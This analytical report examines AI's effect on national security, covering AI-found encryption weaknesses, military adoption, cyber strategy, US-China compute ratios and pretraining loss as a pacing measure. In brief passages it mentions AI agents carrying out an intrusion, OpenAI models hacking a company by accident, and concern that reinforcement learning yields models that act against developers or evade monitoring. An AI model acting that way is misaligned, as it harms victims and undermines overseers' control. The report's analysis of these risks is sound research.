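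The next day, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the warning concerned a discovery separate from Anthropic's research. He said "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He added that it affected algorithms now in use but posed no immediate threat, and that he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (The News International, 2026) reports that the prime minister's office also agreed with the American assessment. The British confirmation is valuable because Britain has its own expert codebreakers. But they learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels, and Whitehouse did not describe how they had checked it.

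On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that the discoveries were theirs (Anthropic, 2026). While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public. They did not disclose their methods, the names of the algorithms or the exact dates of the discoveries.

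Meanwhile a dispute had begun over whether the research should continue. The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked both companies to pause it and to confine further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) added that Google had also made some progress, that officials feared China might steal the work, and that it was unclear whether all the companies had paused. The NSA pushed back against the reports on 8 December, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). The companies' statement did not mention a pause, but it cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

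### How serious the weaknesses are

In a joint statement on 2 December, the NSA and two other American agencies said that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". In its own notice that day, the NSA described "a significant threat", and Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). The statements conflict less than they appear to, because the significant threat in the NSA's notice is the discoveries combined with future quantum computers. A diplomatic cable may also have to stay secret for decades, much longer than a bank payment needs protection. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later.

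The companies have not broken RSA-2048, according to Faisal's press report. This widely used method relies on the difficulty of factoring a 617-digit number. The companies have not said whether they have broken many other methods, including the elliptic-curve signatures that protect bitcoin.

Mathematical weaknesses in ciphers differ enormously in how much they help an attacker. Suppose that breaking a cipher takes 2¹²⁸ steps and that an attacker's computers can perform 10¹⁸ steps a second. A shortcut that makes the attack a million times faster reduces the work to about 2¹⁰⁸ steps, which would still take around 10 million years. A shortcut that reduces it to 2⁷⁰ steps would let the attacker finish in about 20 minutes. Cryptographers would call both serious discoveries, but only the second would let the attacker read encrypted messages.

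VandeHei reports that the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. This could mean that they have a working method that needs more computing power than they have, or that they expect more research by AI to produce one. A working method would be much closer to a usable weapon.

A company could prove a complete break without revealing its method, for example by forging a signature on a message chosen by an outsider. A partial shortcut is harder to demonstrate because nobody can complete the attack. Outsiders would have to check the mathematics, which the companies are keeping secret.

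The actions of organisations that know about the discovery are some evidence of how serious the danger is. Anthropic and OpenAI are moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had expected. The move is expensive and disruptive, so they probably take the danger seriously. But the British agency, which also knows about the discovery, has kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems. It would presumably have brought that date forward if it thought a practical attack was close, unless it feared that a new date would reveal too much.

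No commercial measure would have alerted an official to any of this. The models were unreleased, so they had no users, revenue or place on a leaderboard, and neither company was selling the findings. VandeHei dates the private talks between the companies and the government to the summer. The swings in Anthropic's share price after its listing apparently had other causes. Bitcoin's price rose by about 3 per cent on 5 December and lost the gain within the day, but traders were reacting to an announcement that named no algorithm. Tests on cyber ranges would also have missed the findings, because they measure how well a model moves through a network, not whether it can do new mathematics.

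The strategic value of such a discovery depends on who else has it. If only one state could break a common cipher, it might read its rivals' messages for years, but a public warning gives those rivals a reason to change their systems. Some cannot do so quickly. The NSA notes that cryptography built into a device's hardware may be difficult or impossible to update, so owners may have to replace the device. Until they do, a government that knows the details has an advantage over one that does not. Nobody outside the governments and companies involved can tell how large this advantage is, or whether Chinese researchers have found the same weaknesses.

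### Armed forces and intelligence services

Governments are also using frontier models, though the public evidence is thin. *The End of the Gray Zone* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that Claude was running on classified Pentagon networks, through the data company Palantir, during the January 2026 operation against the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. It remains unclear what the model did there. The paper also reports that American cyber operations briefly cut the power in Caracas as US forces arrived, but these facts do not show that Claude was involved in the power cut.

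The contracts are better documented. In mid-2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, though it may spend much less. If it had paid Anthropic the full amount in the first half of 2026, the payment would have been 1.2 per cent of the company's revenue for that period. Military use could therefore grow several times over without being noticeable in a developer's accounts.

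In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website that gives its roughly 3 million staff access to commercial models. More than a million of them had used it by February 2026. Adoption was fast, but the total includes people who tried the site only once, and a few dozen analysts who use a model to plan operations could matter more than all the other users.

A rare figure for how AI has changed military output comes from Israel. Its former chief of staff said that AI had raised the number of targets its forces identified from about 50 a year to 100 a day, according to Bahrami and colleagues. That is a roughly 730-fold increase. An army cannot use so many targets without reorganising its planning, so the figure is strong evidence that AI has been integrated into operations. It does not show how many of the targets were correct. The figure is also not evidence about frontier AI, because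 the system dates from 2021, before today's general-purpose models.

Researchers track the Chinese military's use of AI mainly through procurement records. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology collected 2,857 AI-related contract notices that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. The contracts went to 1,560 organisations, an average of fewer than two each, which suggests many small purchases from a wide range of suppliers. In October 2025 Reuters reported that a dozen military tenders from that year mentioned DeepSeek and only one mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. A tender shows what a unit wants, but the supplier may deliver late, badly or not at all. The published records also probably omit the most sensitive purchases.

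Anthropic's September report offers some more direct evidence of use. In it, Anthropic accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly forwarding some customers' requests to Claude and presenting the answers as their own models' work. According to CyberScoop, one request contained surveillance footage of a tracked person and came from a user who probably had links to the Chinese military. Anthropic competes with both companies, and one user is weak evidence of how an army uses AI. If the account is right, though, records of Chinese military staff using a Chinese model may partly reflect American capability.

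| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Contract with a spending limit | The military can buy the service | How much it buys, and for what |
| User count | Staff have tried the tool | Whether their work has changed |
| Tender or contract notice | A unit wants a capability or has ordered it | Whether it arrived and works |
| Presence on a secret network during an operation | Officials trusted the model with secret data | What the model did |
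| Change in output | Staff have reorganised their work | Whether the output is right |

Much of the American evidence concerns use, while most of the Chinese evidence concerns purchases. Comparing the two directly could easily overstate the American lead, because American officials announce user numbers and Chinese officials do not. The Pentagon's annual report on China for 2025 judged only that Chinese commercial AI "probably will benefit" the Chinese military's cyber capabilities, which is a forecast and not a finding about current use.

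### Whether cyber capability has strategic effect

Cyber operations have a poor record of coercing governments. Bahrami and colleagues acknowledge this record, though they think AI will change it. Russia attacked Ukraine's communications and energy systems at the start of its 2022 invasion, but Ukraine quickly recovered. Cyberattacks probably helped Russia in Georgia in 2008 and the United States in Venezuela, but in both cases the attacker was far stronger and still needed troops to get what it wanted. The Pentagon conceded in 2023 that cyber capabilities have little deterrent effect when a state holds them in reserve or uses them alone.

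The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer attributes the poor record to a trade-off between speed, intensity and control. Hackers who act quickly have less time to study the target, so their attack is likely to be weak or have unintended effects. If they prepare for longer, a routine software update may lock them out before they are ready. States also find it difficult to threaten rivals with a cyber weapon, because revealing it shows the rival what to repair.

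Bahrami and colleagues argue that these limits come from the human operators. An AI system that keeps finding new weaknesses loses little by revealing one. It can also monitor its hidden access to hundreds of networks at once and restore that access whenever an update removes it. Bahrami and colleagues propose comparing the velocity of attack with the velocity of recovery. If attackers do damage faster than defenders can repair it, effects that would once have been temporary become lasting. The two lead authors work for Dreadnode, which builds AI hacking tools, and Cisco, which sells security products, so both employers benefit when governments take the threat seriously.

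Suppose that defenders can restore 10 systems a day. An attacker who disables 8 a day is a nuisance, because the defenders can keep up, but one who disables 20 a day leaves 300 systems out of action after a month (30 × (20 − 10)). AI that made the first attacker two and a half times as productive would therefore turn a nuisance into a crisis. The same improvement would matter little if the attacker went from 2 a day to 5, because the defenders could still keep up.

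CSIS argues that AI mostly makes existing methods faster, cheaper and available to more people. It expects the largest gains among moderately skilled groups, which can correct a model's mistakes but used to lack staff. This is compatible with what Bahrami and colleagues claim, although officials sometimes take it as a reason to worry less about strategic effects. Attackers can outpace defenders' repairs with familiar methods if those methods become cheap enough. The disagreement is about how close attackers are to that point and whether AI speeds up repair as much as attack.

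There is some evidence that AI helps to repair software. In the 2025 final of a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, automated systems found 86 per cent of the weaknesses that the organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code, and correctly repaired 68 per cent. Bahrami and colleagues still expect attackers to benefit more for the time being, because attackers need only one way in and do not have to follow procurement rules. More than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned in August 2026 that organisations had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, expects attackers to use AI to exploit old systems at scale by 2028, according to Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months*.

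The recorded cases support CSIS's account of attackers' methods. The Chinese group in 2025 used standard tools, the ShinyHunters affiliates stole passwords and tokens, and the Binance thieves held fake job interviews. CSIS's judgement in the spring of 2026 that autonomous attacks were "largely aspirational" now looks weaker. By September, Anthropic had described an intrusion in which AI agents did nearly all the work, and OpenAI's models had hacked a company by accident.

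The Russian group's self-repairing malware most closely matches what Bahrami and colleagues predicted, because it restored the attackers' tools faster than defenders could block them. But the group used it to stay hidden and steal information, not to disable anything or force a concession from Ukraine.

Bahrami and colleagues regard Israel's operations against Iran as the strongest public example of cyber weapons approaching strategic weight. A group linked to Israel disabled about 80 per cent of Iran's petrol stations in October 2021 and about 70 per cent in December 2023, after Iran had had two years to improve its defences. In June 2025, during an Israeli bombing campaign, hackers destroyed data at an Iranian bank and $90 million at a cryptocurrency exchange. These attacks show that a state can strike repeatedly at a time of its choosing. They are weaker evidence about AI, whose role Bahrami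 and colleagues partly infer from how much monitoring such access would require. The first petrol station attack also happened before modern language models were in wide use. None of the listed effects is a concession by Iran, and the bombing in 2025 would have made it hard to credit the hackers with one.

Coercion is also too narrow a test. If North Korea did steal $6.3 billion from Binance, it gained the equivalent of about a fifth of its annual economic output, which outside estimates put at around $30 billion. It will lose some of the money in laundering, but the rest can pay for weapons that sanctions are meant to prevent. Stolen drone designs may help Russia on the battlefield, and broken encryption would help whichever state could read its rival's plans. These change what one state can do to another, even though nobody made a threat. AI's contribution is uncertain in all of them.

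Bahrami and colleagues acknowledged in March 2026 that the public record contained no complete example of a strategic cyber campaign enabled by AI. That absence is only weak evidence that such a campaign is impossible. A state that could disable a rival's power grid for weeks would have good reason to save the capability for a war, since using it earlier would prompt the rival to fix the weaknesses it exploited and perhaps to retaliate. Criminals and spies use their tools all the time, so they account for most of the recorded cases.

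## Computing power as a measure of national strength

Many analysts judge national strength in AI by compute, the computing power available for training and running models. One reason is that a state can't easily hide the data centres that run thousands of copies of a model, whereas it can keep a cyber weapon secret until it needs it. *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, adds that governments can control compute more easily than algorithms or know-how, because chips are physical objects from a narrow supply chain. In late 2026, estimates put American compute at 7 to 10 times China's.

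### Counting chips

Analysts usually estimate a country's total from chip sales, then subtract the chips that buyers have not yet installed. They commonly express the total in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 companies had sold AI chips equivalent to 20 million H100s, of which about 16 million were running. The 16 million figure assumes that a chip takes three months to go into service.

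The count for China involves more guesswork, partly because nobody publishes sales figures for smuggled chips. It includes chips that companies bought legally, chips that smugglers brought in and chips that Huawei and others designed. *Why America Wins*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, counts Huawei chips made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. It notes that China's own manufacturer, SMIC, gets fewer working chips from its production lines and that those chips perform worse.

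Analysts then weight each type of chip, usually by how many operations it performs per second. The choice of weight strongly affects estimates of China's computing power. The H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with export controls, performs about 15 per cent as many operations per second as an H100 but reads data from memory about 20 per cent faster. Training depends mainly on operations per second, while memory speed often limits how fast a model can write an answer. A million H20s would therefore count as 150,000 H100s for training, but as up to 1.2 million for some of the work of answering users. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity for running AI agents also grew faster than its compute, by 4.6-fold in a year compared with 2.6-fold.

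### Compute owned, accessible and in use

Chinese companies can rent advanced chips that they do not own. According to TechSpot, American rules barred direct exports of the most advanced Nvidia chips to China but let data-centre operators in permitted countries buy them and rent them to Chinese customers. A Biden administration rule on chip exports, since withdrawn, would have closed this gap. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained models in Southeast Asia, where Chinese customers have reserved much of the planned capacity for five to seven years.

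The American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts Chinese companies from renting chips located outside China. It may have reduced the compute these companies can access, without changing how many chips they own. An analyst who counts only chips inside China would miss both the rentals and the effect of the rule.

American companies own far more compute than their leading laboratories use. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million H100s at the end of 2025, less than a quarter of the world total. Epoch AI also thinks that Google DeepMind used slightly under half of Google's compute. Much of the rest serves cloud customers, some of whom run Chinese models (Bresnick 2026, *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*).

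### Estimates from 7 to 1 to 10 to 1

In October 2026, *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026), written for the research group Forethought, put the American lead in computing power at about 9 to 1. Two weeks later, Dan Wang put it at roughly 7 to 1, without giving a source or method. In December, *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, gave one figure for the five largest laboratories and another for national use. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* and the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gave earlier estimates in 2025.

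| Estimate by | Date | What it compares | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | May 2025 | Total capacity (77% and 12%) | 6.4 to 1 |
| Astral Codex Ten | November 2025 | Total operations | 10 to 1 |
| Parrack | October 2026 | AI compute | 9 to 1 |
| Wang, in Freedom Frequency | November 2026 | Compute capacity | 7 to 1 |
| IFP | December 2026 | Five largest laboratories | 10 to 1 |
| IFP | December 2026 | National use | 8 to 1 |

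Rented chips could account for much of the spread. If American companies own 90 units of compute and Chinese companies own 10, the ratio is 9 to 1. If the Chinese companies also rent 2 of the American units, they can use 12 and the American companies can use 88, so the ratio falls to 7.3 to 1. Smuggled chips have a similar effect, because China's total is smaller and leaving chips out of it changes the ratio a lot. Counting rented and smuggled chips could reconcile Parrack with Wang, although nobody can check Wang's figure.

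The estimates are a poor guide to the trend. Astral Codex Ten thought in 2025 that the lead was growing, and Wang thought the same a year later, yet Wang's ratio is lower than Astral Codex Ten's. Differences in what people count seem to be larger than a year's change in the lead. Spending plans are better evidence that the lead is growing. Chan reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba planned to spend a little over $53 billion over three years.

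### Turning compute into researchers and workers

Parrack thinks the United States could accept slower frontier research for the sake of safety while continuing to deploy AI, because its main advantage is a lead of several years in compute, and its lead of a few months in research matters less. His estimate of the compute lead is plausible. If China's compute grew 2.6-fold a year, the worldwide rate, it would take 2.3 years to grow ninefold and reach the present American level (ln 9 / ln 2.6).

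Parrack's argument has two parts, and the first concerns research. A laboratory with more compute can test more ideas at once, and as models become capable of doing research, it can also run more AI researchers. He estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. Some experiments have to wait for the results of others, so research does not speed up in proportion to compute. He therefore expects the American laboratory's research to be about 1.9 times as fast when the two sides' models are equally good.

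A formula that Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, takes from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt helps to show why the advantage should grow as models improve:

rate of software progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

L is research labour, human or AI, and C is the compute available for research. If people do all the research and both laboratories have equally good staff, 3.5 times the compute makes progress 1.76 times as fast (3.5^0.45). If AI does all the research, the laboratory with more compute also has 3.5 times the labour, and because the exponents add up to 1, its progress is 3.5 times as fast. The same lead in chips therefore multiplies the rate of progress by about twice as much when AI does the research. The exponents are rough assumptions, and the result for AI research ignores the delays that Parrack allows for.

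The second part of the argument is that if American and Chinese models were equally good, the United States could deploy about nine times as many AI workers in its economy and armed forces. Parrack says this would be enough to put several AI defenders against every Chinese AI attacker. He treats nine as a minimum. If China had one unit of compute and the United States had nine, and each spent half a unit on research, the United States would have 8.5 units left for deployment and China would have 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1.

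The 17 to 1 figure is based on the United States matching China's research effort only once. If four competing American laboratories each matched it, they would use 2 units in total, and the ratio would be 14 to 1. Many of the remaining chips would also be in use for customers' work.

### How the argument could fail

Parrack considers what would happen if China pooled its compute and the United States could not. Epoch AI's figures suggest that this is a serious problem. If the two countries had 89 per cent of the compute running at the end of 2025, as RAND's shares imply, and it was split 9 to 1 in the United States' favour, China had the equivalent of about 1.4 million H100s. A single Chinese project using half of that would have had about 700,000. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had fewer than 1.33 million each on average, so matching the project would have taken more than half of a typical laboratory's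 compute, whereas Parrack expects it to take only a small fraction. But pooling would be difficult for China too, since its chips belong to rival companies, are of many types and are partly abroad.

Export controls could also fail while the United States is going slowly, and a single decision could change the balance of computing power considerably. When Washington was considering whether to allow sales of Nvidia's B30A chip to China, IFP calculated that the B30A would be more than 12 times as powerful as the H20. With it, Chinese laboratories could have built supercomputers as powerful as American ones at a similar cost. If factories could not make more chips, each B30A sold to China would also have left fewer for other buyers.

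Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, describes a choice between trading the controls away in talks with China and enforcing them strictly, and predicts an outcome in between. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, argues that controls can delay China but can't secure lasting American leadership. A delay may be enough for Parrack's purpose if the slowdown is short. Wang thinks Chinese chips are at least a decade from being competitive. If so, the main risks until then would be smuggling, rental and American permission.

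Parrack still worries that the United States could lose its research lead by accident. He suggests that it could devote, say, twice as much compute to research as China does and still extend its lead, with compute left over for safety and security. That would require knowing how much compute China uses for research, which is harder to estimate than how many chips it has. If Chinese models pulled ahead, running more American ones might not compensate. For example, nine times as many copies of Kimi K3 would probably not have matched the leading American models at building browser exploits.

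He also warns that China could erase the American research lead by stealing model weights or copying algorithms. Running stolen weights still requires chips, so theft would weaken the deployment advantage less than the research lead.

### Capable models from small training runs

The main argument against using compute as an indicator is that laboratories need less and less of it to reach a given level of capability. In 2025, CNAS estimated that the amount needed halves every eight months, a nearly threefold reduction each year. Epoch AI thinks the reduction is several-fold a year and possibly tenfold or more.

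In December 2026, Anthropic published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how well its models predict text. The company's chief science officer also disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took no more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took considerably less (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the count includes reinforcement learning as well as the initial training on text.

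Any large Chinese company can obtain the equipment for a training run of that size. Tencent's 15,000 rented B200s are equivalent to about 34,000 H100s, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations per second. If training used 40 per cent of that capacity, the chips would complete 10²⁶ operations in just under three months. Tencent's rented chips provide about 0.2 per cent of the computing power running worldwide at the end of 2025.

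backslashN thinks this is very bad news for international agreements that would rely on monitoring large clusters of chips. Vladimir Nesov, replying to the post, pointed out that "most" leaves room for the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. If Fable took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and methods have since become three times as efficient, a new model of the same strength would still need 10²⁶. Those numbers are guesses. Nesov had earlier estimated that Anthropic used about 50,000 H100s' worth of compute to train its Opus 4 models, and after the disclosure he lowered this to perhaps 25,000. If well-informed outsiders can be wrong by a factor of two about an American company, estimates for secretive Chinese projects are probably worse.

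The size of a single training run and a country's total compute are different indicators, and Kaplan's figure mainly discredits the first. RAND notes that even American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* compares compute to factory equipment. A manufacturer with one production line can build an excellent flagship product, but it can't make many units or test many new designs. Similarly, China can train a competitive model but has less capacity to serve customers, sell AI services abroad and support many laboratories at once.

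Experiments also take compute, including failed ones that never become part of a released model. An official who saw only the final training run would miss most of the compute Anthropic used to learn how to make that run small. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

Better algorithms may also favour whoever has more chips. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many innovations help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In his hypothetical example, a new design multiplies efficiency by 1.1 in a small run and by 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. A laboratory limited to small runs would gain less from the design than one with more chips, even if both learned of it on the same day.

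When innovations work equally well at every scale, a lead in compute can be expressed as a lead in time. Suppose one laboratory has 3.5 times as much training compute as another that uses the same methods. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, the smaller laboratory will trail by about 14 months (8 × log₂ 3.5). If it falls tenfold a year, the lag will be six and a half months (12 × log₁₀ 3.5), close to what CAISI and Epoch AI have measured between American and Chinese models.

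The conversion may explain why CNAS was wrong to forecast that countries without access to new chips would quickly be priced out of frontier research. Chinese laboratories have stayed within months of the frontier, although smuggled and rented chips, distillation and their own engineering probably also helped them do so.

### Electricity

Future compute also depends on electricity, which limits the United States more than China. If an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its server and cooling, China's 1.4 million H100-equivalents would need about 2 gigawatts. That is a thousandth of the generating capacity China has added since 2020, though much of the new capacity is solar and wind power that runs only part of the time. The United States' 12.8 million or so would need about 18 gigawatts, or 9 per cent of the capacity it has added over the same period. The American share is probably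 lower than this, because newer chips need less power for the same computation and some American-owned chips are abroad, but it is rising quickly.

China also has 39 nuclear power plants under construction and the United States has none, according to Freedom Frequency. Wang used to think that such advantages would let China win in the long run, but changed his mind because China lacks the chips to use the power. CNAS warns that slow permits could hold back American data centres. One way around this is to build abroad, as in the 2025 agreement for a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. Analysts would probably count the chips there as American compute, although they would depend on another government for power.

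## Unreleased models and the speed of AI research

An analyst cannot determine how good a laboratory's best model is from its chip count alone. Laboratories use their strongest models internally before releasing them, often for months, and never release some of them. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that in December 2026 Anthropic published a chart that included three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model at the time. Like the models behind the cryptography findings, it did not appear in commercial measures or public rankings.

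Outside testing has mostly followed the release calendar as well. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 as part of the preparations for their release. But since January 2025 it has argued that such tests do not manage risk adequately, because a model can be dangerous while only its developer has it. A test timed for a launch may come months after staff began using the model, and a model that the company never launches may never be tested by outsiders.

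Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models for a report on the risk of AI agents causing harm inside the companies (backlist, *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*). Each company could decide which of its non-public evidence METR published.

AI companies can also get more out of a model than their customers can. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), thinks these companies run their models with roughly 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users do. A government that bought access to a public model would therefore learn little about what its developer could do with it.

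### Pretraining loss

Developers train a language model in two main stages, pretraining and reinforcement learning. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, and pretraining loss measures how well it does this.

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate a model's loss, using the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The tester does the same for every token in the test text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results. This average is the loss, also called log-perplexity, and lower is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50 per cent would have a loss of 0.69 (−ln 0.5).

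A laboratory can calculate a model's loss as soon as pretraining ends, before reinforcement learning, safety testing or product development. Kaplan notes that researchers use the loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Lorica (2026) writes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that the loss has also remained informative while many benchmarks became too easy.

Laboratories used to keep these figures secret. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's figures going back to GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) acknowledged that publishing them gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but he wanted laboratories to agree on common limits, based partly on loss, that they would not cross until they were better at understanding and monitoring their models.

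GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce OpenAI's groundbreaking results in mathematics. Across these three models, the typical probability given to the right token (the geometric mean) rose from 37 per cent to 40 and then 47. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know what they will be. Officials can therefore use loss as a warning that new abilities are coming, but not to predict whether those abilities will be in hacking or mathematics.

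### The sevenfold acceleration

In the METR analysis *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's published losses, excluding its unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. At the newer rate, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months, compared with nearly three years at the older rate.

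The older rate was low partly because OpenAI's pretraining had stalled. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 was hardly better than GPT-4 by this measure, although almost three years separated them. In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that the obvious explanation is a backlog. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once.

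If gw is right, an average over both periods is fairer than either period's rate. Loss fell by 0.15 between GPT-4, released in March 2023, and the model behind the mathematics results. If that model dates from about September 2026, loss fell by an average of 0.043 a year, about twice METR's older rate and just over a quarter of the newer one. A backlog can appear only once, so another year of falls at the recent pace would be strong evidence against this explanation.

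The measurement may also be flawed. OpenAI tests its models on a fairly small amount of its own code, which it keeps out of their training. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart may not correct for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens. He thinks it possible but unlikely that the shape of the curve is an artefact.

Laboratories also split text into tokens differently, which makes their models' losses even harder to compare. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 90, the one that splits it into 100 tokens has a loss of 0.90 per token, while one that splits it into 120 has a loss of 0.75 and looks much better. According to Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which alone makes their losses look lower.

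### Kaplan's three drawbacks

Anthropic replied on 4 December with its own curve, which goes back to its first model in 2023. Kaplan welcomed Pachocki's proposal but thought loss had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

Most importantly, loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). At the recent pace of about 14 points a year, the ten-point gap between the oldest and the newest equals more than eight months of progress at the frontier. OpenAI's models differed even more.

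| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. An intelligence service that knew only the models' losses would also have wrongly judged GPT-4.5 to be the greater concern.

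Another drawback, as 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) explains, is that a laboratory could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model, by changing its training arrangements or the format of the test. Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on pretraining would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and some evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents.

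The last two objections concern a limit that laboratories would have reason to evade. They matter less to an official who only wants to track progress, at least until the figures have consequences for the laboratories.

METR has tried to explain why loss broke its trend in 2026 while two capability indices did not. In a research note of 5 December, it suggested that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Loss measures one prediction at a time, but most tests let a model reason at length before it answers. A model that learned to reason well could therefore score higher on tests with no change in loss, as o1 did. METR describes the idea as a hypothesis and the note as less thoroughly reviewed than its usual work.

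Besides loss, Kaplan wants to track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best public evidence on how much AI speeds up research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From August to October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined internal data and held about 15 interviews at the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw test scores for unreleased models but did not try the models themselves. They dated each of those models by when it became available to most employees, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

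Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 times or 3 times. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, where a computer or an expert can check the result.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (1.3 to 3) |
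| Scores on Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, other statistical assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same index, models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR gives two possible explanations for the low figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

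METR guesses that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If so, the pace would have risen to about 1.2 times its old level without AI, and AI made it about 1.7 times as fast as that (2/1.2). This would be compatible with Anthropic's public statement in August, reported by Benzinga (2026), that AI had significantly sped up its research but not yet doubled its pace.

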